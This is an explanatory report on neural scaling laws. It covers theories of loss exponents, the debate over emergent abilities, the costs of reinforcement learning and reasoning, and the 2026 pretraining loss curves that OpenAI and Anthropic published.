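The structure of the data can also explain the role of training time. Statisticians can split the variation in a dataset into independent directions, each with a strength (an *eigenvalue* of the covariance matrix). In photographs, overall brightness varies a great deal from picture to picture, while a particular fine texture varies very little. The list of strengths is the *spectrum*. In many datasets it roughly follows a power law, in which direction i has strength

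λ_i = i^−(1+α)

A linear model trained with squared error learns each direction separately, and its error in direction i shrinks as e^(−λ_i × t), where t is training time. If the right answer depends equally on every direction, the loss is proportional to the sum of

λ_i × e^(−2 × λ_i × t)

over all the directions. At time t, the model has almost finished learning the directions whose strength is well above 1/t and has hardly begun on those well below it. The border is near i = t^(1/(1+α)). The remaining loss is the combined strength of the directions beyond the border, which is the same sum as for rare patterns, and it falls as t^−(α/(1+α)).

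With α = 0.5, the hundredth direction is a thousandth as strong as the first and takes a thousand times as long to learn. The error in each direction falls exponentially, but the sum of these errors falls as a power law because the model learns the directions at very different speeds. If all the directions were equally strong, the total loss would also fall exponentially.

If such a model trains until it stops improving, its loss falls as D^−α when data are scarce and as N^−α when parameters are scarce. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this in linear models that used random features of MNIST digits, where the spectrum of the features was close to a power law. They also linked the spectrum to geometry. For sufficiently smooth functions on a d-dimensional space, the strengths must fall at least as fast as a power law whose exponent depends on d. So in linear models, the geometric and spectral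 accounts largely describe the same thing.

The derivation covers linear models and extremely wide networks that behave like them. Language models are neither, and they train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu argues that using cross-entropy changes the result completely, because a language model's progress becomes slow even when nothing in the data follows a power law.

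### Many features in few dimensions

Another explanation attributes the effect of size to the network's own limits. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and probably many more concepts, but most models use vectors of at most a few thousand numbers to do so. If each feature needed its own dimension, a model of width m could represent only m features. A model can represent more by giving features overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*. The overlap causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

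Geometry limits how small the interference can be. If n directions share m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two of them is at least

(n − m) / (m × (n − 1))

Three directions in a plane can be spread at most 120 degrees apart, and the formula gives the correct squared overlap of 1/4. For 50,000 directions, it gives a minimum of 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. When the number of directions n is much larger than the number of dimensions m, the minimum is about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the interference. This holds regardless of how common the features are.

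Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested the idea on a small network that compressed as many as 10,240 features into a much smaller number of dimensions, m, and reconstructed them. They adjusted the weight decay to control how much the features' directions overlapped. With little overlap, the network kept the most common features and dropped the rest, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, just as in the rare-pattern account. With strong overlap, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line.

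The data changed the exponent only when a few features were much more common than the rest. If the frequency of the kth most common feature fell as k^−s with s above 1.5, the exponent rose from 1 to about 2 × (s − 1). For the tokens in ordinary text, s is close to 1.

The same paper examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the vectors for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depended on size fell as m^−α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the predicted value of 1.

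These results do not isolate the effect of width, because wider models usually also have more layers. The small network had no transformer layers, so it cannot show how much of the loss comes from the processing between input and output. The experiments also do not explain why the loss falls with more data or longer training.

### Softmax and the one-third exponent

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. With only two tokens, a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring token a probability of 88%, a lead of 4 gives 98% and a lead of 8 gives 99.97%. A model must therefore learn to spread its scores widely to make confident predictions.

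Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, argue that this requirement slows down training. A *peaked* distribution is one that puts most of the probability on a few options, as next-token distributions often do. A follow-up paper, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, makes the reasoning easier to picture. Suppose the model already ranks the candidates correctly but the spread of its scores, β, is still too small:

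1. In most contexts the favorite is well ahead, and the penalty disappears exponentially as β grows. The loss that remains comes from close calls, in which the top two scores are nearly equal.
2. If contexts vary smoothly, the share of close calls is proportional to 1/β, so the removable loss is c / β for some constant c.
3. The slope of this loss has size c / β². Gradient descent raises β at a rate proportional to the slope, so β grows ever more slowly. Solving dβ/dτ = c / β² gives β³ = 3 × c × τ, if β starts near zero.
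4. The spread therefore grows as τ^(1/3), and the removable loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

Here τ measures training time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. The argument requires only peaked distributions and some near-ties between the top outcomes, not a power law in the data. It applies while β is large but still well below the spread that would match the true probabilities.

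Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer network with 128 possible outputs. The loss fell almost exponentially when the target distributions were flat, but approached a power law with an exponent of 1/3 when they were sharply peaked. Giving the data a power-law structure did not change the exponent. The researchers then measured the loss of Pythia models at many points during training. After they subtracted a fitted constant for each model, the curves for different sizes coincided, with exponents close to 1/3.

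One measurement did not fit, because the spread of Pythia's output scores grew roughly as τ^(1/3) at first but then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling on the same curve. Liu and colleagues suggested in that first paper that the weights were changing direction instead of growing, but they could not derive the exponent for that case.

In the follow-up paper, Liu and colleagues propose another cause, the softmax in attention, which sets how much weight to give each earlier token. In some parts of Pythia's attention, the spread of the scores kept growing roughly as τ^(1/3). To test this explanation, they bypassed the output softmax by training a model with 160 million parameters to copy the raw output scores of a finished Pythia model, using squared error. The spread of the output scores leveled off, but the spread of some attention scores kept growing, and the later part of the error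 curve still had an exponent near 1/3.

This is good evidence that the output softmax is not the only bottleneck. It is also a reason for caution about the rest of the theory. The first paper matched the exponent even though it probably identified the wrong part of the network, so matching an exponent is only weak evidence for a particular mechanism.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine these results into one formula:

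L = c_τ / τ^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ + L₀

L₀ is the irreducible loss and ℓ is the number of layers. The term for layers rests on evidence that successive layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out. N is about 12 × m² × ℓ, so if width m and depth ℓ grow in proportion, N grows as m³ and the sum of the two size terms falls as N^(−1/3). If each token appears only once, τ is roughly proportional to D. Parameters and tokens should then grow in proportion to each other, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, and the removable loss falls as C^(−1/6). Ten times the compute removes 32% of it, about the same as in the corrected Chinchilla formula.

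The formula fits the Chinchilla results and those of Farseer, another family of language models. But for these fits Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and left out Chinchilla runs with too little training. When Liu let the exponents vary, the best 200 or so Chinchilla runs gave 0.98 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The data exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3. This may be because D is not exactly proportional to τ, since the learning rate and batch size can change with the length of the run.

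### Whether better data could make the curve steeper

The accounts make different predictions about how the exponents are related and what could change them:

| | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Can ordinary changes in the data alter the exponents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Chinchilla fit | 0.35 | 0.37 | |
| Rare patterns, with α = 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Geometry, with d = 11.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Yes |
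| Liu and Gore | 0.33 | 0.33 | No |

The explanations based on rare patterns and on geometry use the exponent for parameters from the Chinchilla fit, so they predict only the exponent for data. Liu and Gore's theory gives both exponents without a fit, although the measured values were public long before the theory.

Liu and Gore think better data can lower the coefficients, such as c_τ, but not change the exponents. Lower coefficients would still be valuable. If the exponent for data is 1/3, cutting the coefficient by 20% helps as much as nearly doubling the data. That benefit equals the same multiple of data at every scale, whereas the benefit of a higher exponent grows. Suppose two datasets give the same loss today, one with an exponent of 1/3 and the other with 0.4. After both grow a thousandfold, the first would need four times as much data again to match the second's loss. After both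 grow another thousandfold, it would need 16 times as much.

Zou and colleagues expect such gains from curated data, in which rare patterns make up a smaller share. One way to reduce that share is to remove rare patterns, which leaves a network less to learn. Its loss on similar text then falls faster, but it may know less about whatever the developer removed. A fair comparison would have to test every model on the same uncurated text.

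Several results suggest that the exponent does depend on the data. Hestness and colleagues found that the exponents for data differed widely between fields but hardly depended on the network's design. Bahri and colleagues' experiment with noisy images also suggests that the data affect the exponent. Henighan and colleagues found exponents for compute of 0.19 for the smallest images and 0.10 for larger ones, whereas Liu and Gore's formula would give 0.17 for both.

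None of these results is decisive. Some of the fits left out the irreducible loss, and the image classifiers saw the same pictures many times. The one-third law applies only to peaked distributions, and the colors of neighboring pixels may be less predictable than words.

The evidence on the other side comes from Pythia, Chinchilla, OLMo (another open family that Liu's group checked) and Farseer, which are all language models trained on large collections of text. These models show that similar exponents can appear across developers, but not what the exponents would be if the text had a very different mix of common and rare patterns.

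Both sides may be right about different stages of training. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses measurements of text to predict an exponent for data of 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore accept that this matches early language-model training, when predictions are still fairly flat. They argue that softmax becomes the main influence later, as predictions become more peaked, and that the exponent then rises to about 1/3. In their September paper, Liu and colleagues object that the lower estimate ignores irreducible loss, which would make the measured exponent too small. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports experiments in which the loss follows a power law although the data do not, so a power law in the data is not necessary, though it could still affect the exponent.

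Researchers also disagree about whether developers need more text at all. Liu and Gore argue that the number of update steps is the real limit, so a developer with a large and varied dataset could keep lowering the loss by reusing it. Muennighoff and colleagues found experimentally that reuse helps only up to a point, because text loses most of its value after many passes.

If the network sets the exponents, a better design might improve them. Liu predicts that progress will come from new architectures, and gives C^(−1/2) as the most optimistic estimate for the removable loss. Halving that loss would then take four times the compute, compared with 64 times under C^(−1/6). This is speculation about networks that nobody has built yet. Whether the network sets the exponents could be tested sooner by training the same networks on several texts whose shares of rare patterns differ in a known way,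 over a wide enough range of sizes to measure each text's irreducible loss separately.

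## 2022 to 2025: from lower loss to better performance, and doubts about further scaling

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but customers pay for the tasks it completes. In 2022, researchers listed many tests on which models scored no better than guessing as compute grew tenfold several times, then improved sharply. By late 2024, people worried that larger pretraining runs no longer made models much more useful, and developers began to use more of their compute in other ways.

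### How a steady fall in loss becomes a sudden gain

Suppose a task has ten steps, such as writing the ten digits of an answer, and one mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p^10. The loss per step is −ln p, so the success rate is e^(−10 × loss). The table assumes that every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss per step, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3:

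| Compute | Loss per step | p | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 1.6 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 times | 0.8 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 times | 0.4 | 0.67 | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 times | 0.2 | 0.82 | 8.2 | 13.5% |
| 10,000 times | 0.1 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 36.8% |
| 100,000 times | 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 60.7% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero, and the third would get about two right. The next three would score about 14, 37 and 61. The loss had been falling at the same rate throughout, but someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

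### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

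In one of their cases, GPT-3 had failed to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. PaLM, a Google model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, beat chance on the same task after training with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. More scale was enough, so a failure at one size is weak evidence that the next size will fail too.

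Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from how answers are scored. On BIG-bench, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability.

They tested the argument on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The ability appeared abruptly when they scored answers by exact match, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts, where p is the chance of getting each digit right and L is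 the number of digits. For LaMDA, they replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They noted that exact matching can hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-bench tasks they found that the loss improved even in small models whose scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that the loss did not predict the model size at which the score would start to rise.

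In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) more directly challenged the view that sudden jumps in performance come from all-or-nothing scoring. They scored models on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of exams in Chinese, using two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability of the right answer. Performance still began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them, and van Duijn and colleagues still present the question as contested in 2026.

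The dispute matters more to forecasters than to customers. A developer can use finer measures to detect progress in small models before the all-or-nothing score improves. But a customer who needs all ten digits to be correct gains nothing when the average number of correct digits rises from 4.5 to 6.7, so the jump in the all-or-nothing score is real for that customer.

### Forecasting accuracy from training compute

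Forecasters had usually worked in two stages, from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, skip the loss and fit

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. The ten-step task follows this formula exactly, because −ln of its success rate is ten times the loss per step. On a logarithmic compute axis the formula gives an S-shaped curve, with the fastest gains in the middle. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20%.

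Krajewski and colleagues carried out 130 training runs, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and measured accuracy on 12 tests. They fitted curves to the runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used them to predict accuracy for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, predicting accuracy directly gave an average error of 1.5 points, while two-stage methods, which forecast loss first and then accuracy, gave 4.4 to 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors in the forecast loss that carry over into the forecast accuracy.

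These forecasts do not settle the dispute over emergence. The fits used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, so they cannot predict when a score will first rise above chance. They also apply to only one mixture of training data. When the team trained models on web pages alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. The forecasts extrapolated by a factor of 6.7, compared with a factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's earlier forecast of GPT-4's programming results.

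### Late 2024 and the reception of GPT-4.5

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported that Google and Anthropic had also had disappointing results. In early 2025 there were still no models much larger than GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that this kind of scaling had "run into challenges".

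Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in December that pretraining as then practiced would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of data does not, because there is only one internet. Hoffmann and colleagues' law requires more text as compute grows, and reusing text helps only up to a point.

The disappointing models may still have followed the scaling laws, which predict that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Outsiders could not check, because the companies had not published the losses.

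OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Reviewers liked its writing and general knowledge, but many thought the improvement was small for the price. Developers paid 15 to 30 times as much per token as they did for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a more systematic comparison. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Any single test soon becomes useless for tracking progress, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. They therefore combined about 40 tests, and assumed that each model has one capability number and each test has a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a test is an S-shaped function of

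slope × (capability − difficulty)

A computer then finds the numbers that best reproduce the known scores of about 200 models. Two models can be compared this way even if they took different tests. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI lists these scores:

| Model | Release | ECI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
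| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| GPT-4o, updated version | November 2024 | 129.8 | 120.6 to 133.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 | 131.4 to 139.3 |

GPT-4.5 scored 11 points above GPT-4, which had scored 7 points above GPT-3.5. The ranges are too wide to tell whether the later gain was really larger, but the scores don't suggest that progress had stopped. GPT-4.5 disappointed people largely because other models scored higher or cost less. OpenAI's o1, released ten weeks earlier, had scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5 by a different method. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which matched GPT-4.5's score at a small fraction of the price, and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service.

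### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which writes out a long *chain of thought* before it answers. Wei and colleagues had found that asking a model to write out its steps helped only above about 10^23 FLOP of training compute. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o1's reasoning, and reported that the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed.

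The method gives a developer two more ways to spend compute. It can train the model for longer with reinforcement learning, which is a one-time cost, or let the model reason for longer on each question, which costs money every time. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high school students, the results were:

| Model and method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
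| o1, most common answer from 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, 1,000 attempts ranked by a trained scoring function | 93% |

OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and one against the compute used for reasoning. The compute axes were logarithmic and the points in both graphs lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy. OpenAI left the amounts of compute off the graphs.

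People who compared anonymous answers preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

### A ceiling on reinforcement learning

A straight line cannot continue past 100%, and it may bend much earlier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which practiced repeatedly on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They measured its success rate, R, on 1,000 other problems from the same collection and fitted

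R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply it improves. With B at 1.7, the value for their longest run, the formula gives:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 9% |
| One half | 24% |
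| Equal | 50% |
| 2 times | 76% |
| 4 times | 91% |
| 10 times | 98% |

That run took 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted an S-curve to the first half and predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the success rate leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 1.0. When the team left out more of the early points, the power law's prediction fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's barely moved. The two formulas are almost identical close to the ceiling, but the power law failed because fitting it to early results put the ceiling in the wrong place.

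The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training method. In one comparison, calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, beat the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so a better pretrained model also makes reinforcement learning more productive. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared methods only in short runs could choose the wrong one.

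Short runs may not reveal a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to gains from reinforcement learning, with compute on a logarithmic axis, and both fitted the measured range well. For a model trained on mathematics, the S-curve's ceiling on two of the tests was 100%, which is just the highest possible score.

### What the gains cost

In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* used OpenAI's graphs to estimate how much compute these gains required. A hundredfold increase in reasoning compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take roughly 10,000 times the compute. A later graph for OpenAI's o3 model was consistent with this estimate, with accuracy rising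 from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning had looked cheap only because developers started with so little of it:

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Effect on the total of ten times the reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
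| 100% | 2 | 5.5 times |

xAI indicated in July 2025 that its Grok 4 model had reached the last row. Ord expected the other leading developers to reach it soon, and thought the cheap gains would end after perhaps one more tenfold increase. He roughly estimated that matching the effect of 100 times more pretraining would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

The other part of the objection is the cost of use. Ord estimates that most of the early improvement came from longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example, rather than from better use of each token. Ord also found that the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so steady gains required exponentially more tokens. Unlike the cost of a training run, this cost grows with every question users ask.

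Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reasoning for longer often improves performance more than additional reinforcement learning does, but disputes both estimates. The 10,000-fold figure depends on a few points from graphs without numbers on the compute axis, and better training methods can make the curve steeper. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance also falls quickly, very roughly by 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, which cost about a third as much despite its higher price per token. Such savings make existing abilities cheaper to use, but do not lower the initial cost of reaching new ones.

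Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues against treating all growth in the cost of using models alike, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, one model does a one-hour task for $5, and a later model does a ten-hour task for $50. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but it is still 5% of what the person would charge. If the later model needed $500, the share would be 50%, and further advances of that kind would make the model more expensive than the person.

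Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind, with some exceptions, such as the work behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgment, since its graphs use invented data. Comparing how fast costs and task lengths grow would test it, and Ord also asks which grows faster. If costs do, the best AI agents become less competitive with people as they improve.

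There is still reason to train larger models even when models can reason for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of reasoning tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at any reasoning budget. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times more compute in use to perform equally well. Similarly, Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts at programming problems helped more when the model had received more training compute. A firm with many users therefore has good reason to keep paying for training.

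### Faster progress after reasoning models appeared

Whatever the cost, measured progress sped up. In Epoch AI's scores, the ECI frontier rose by about 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, against about 6 for models without reasoning:

| | Earlier model | Later model | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | GPT-4, March 2023: 125.8 | GPT-4.5, February 2025: 137.2 | 6 |
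| With reasoning | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025: 154.0 | 15 |

The figure for reasoning models is 15 points a year when calculated from the endpoints alone, and 13 when a straight line is fitted through every record in between.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Two separate straight lines fitted best on three measures (the ECI, a mathematics index, and the length of tasks that models can complete), with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. A single line fitted best on a fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools.

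The three measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check. The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain, because developers increased reinforcement learning and reasoning at about the same time. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1.

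The trend reflects better methods as well as more compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, so part of the rise would have happened even if training runs had stopped growing.

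## 2026: the laboratories' published loss curves and the size of training runs

Until late 2026, companies rarely published the loss of their leading models. In November and December, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic did, so outsiders could compare progress in pretraining with progress on tests. The companies did not publish the training compute behind each figure. A larger run, better data or a better method can each lower the loss, so the curves alone cannot show whether training runs are still growing.

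### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on November 22, gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as loss. Each figure describes the *base model*, the network as it stands after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as held out from training. The more exact figures here come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the published charts:

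| Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |

A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that GPT-3.5 gave the actual next token a geometric average probability of e^−0.99, or 37%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the average is e^−0.761, or 47%. The difference compounds with each token, so over ten tokens GPT-6.2 Astra gives the actual sequence about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

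Pachocki links these figures to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought, and models with a loss below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems after it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the account but points out that it doesn't show that the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since OpenAI was improving everything else at the same time.

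OpenAI also does not know the irreducible loss of its test text, a limitation that Mint's *Explained* quotes from the essay. This makes it hard to estimate from the curve how much compute an improvement would take. Suppose that, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removed about a third of the removable loss on this code. An irreducible loss of either 0.3 or 0.6 would fit the published numbers. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra with unchanged methods would take roughly 5 times the compute if it were 0.3, and roughly 40 times if it were 0.6.

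### The change of pace in February 2026

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, analyzed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to the models' losses by release date, leaving out the unreleased model. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

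The size of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier rate is so low that a small correction to it changes the multiple a lot. If it had been 0.035 a year instead of 0.022, the recent fall would be only about 4.5 times as fast.

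According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI mainly credits long-term investment in research and compute in a footnote, and only partly credits automated research, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), gives a more ordinary version of the same story in *gw's Shortform*. In this version, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the bend in METR's graph. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four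 months, so there was time for at least one more large run.

If this is right, part of the fall in loss comes from catching up, and the pace should ease once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and chips. The unreleased model does not settle whether that will happen. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about two months of progress at the new rate and sixteen at the old one. OpenAI would have to release a model that good by early 2027 to stay on METR's steeper line.

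### Whether the bend could be an artifact

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but says it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data of this kind.

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may distort these figures. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures allow for the change. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before has a loss per token about 5% higher, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 in the old units, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. OpenAI's flat years would have been less flat than they look. A change of tokenizer in 2024 could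 therefore exaggerate the bend, but it could not produce the drop among the 2026 models unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The curve also covers only one company's code, which is a narrow sample of text. Models trained on more code, or on more recent code, may improve faster on this sample than on ordinary prose. A second curve on a different kind of text would help to rule this out.

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said this was close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are comparable because they use the same tokenizer. Suleyman suggested that laboratories with other tokenizers may have to report bits per byte, which does not depend on how a model divides up text. Microsoft's result shows that another developer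 can make the same measurement, but a single new model cannot confirm the shape of OpenAI's curve over time.

### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 study of scaling laws, published the losses of Anthropic's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. Pachocki had proposed basing such limits on loss in combination with other measurements.

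| Date | Anthropic model | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), citing Kaplan's article, reports that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, because each company uses its own text and units. Anthropic's numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, which does not mean that its models predict better.

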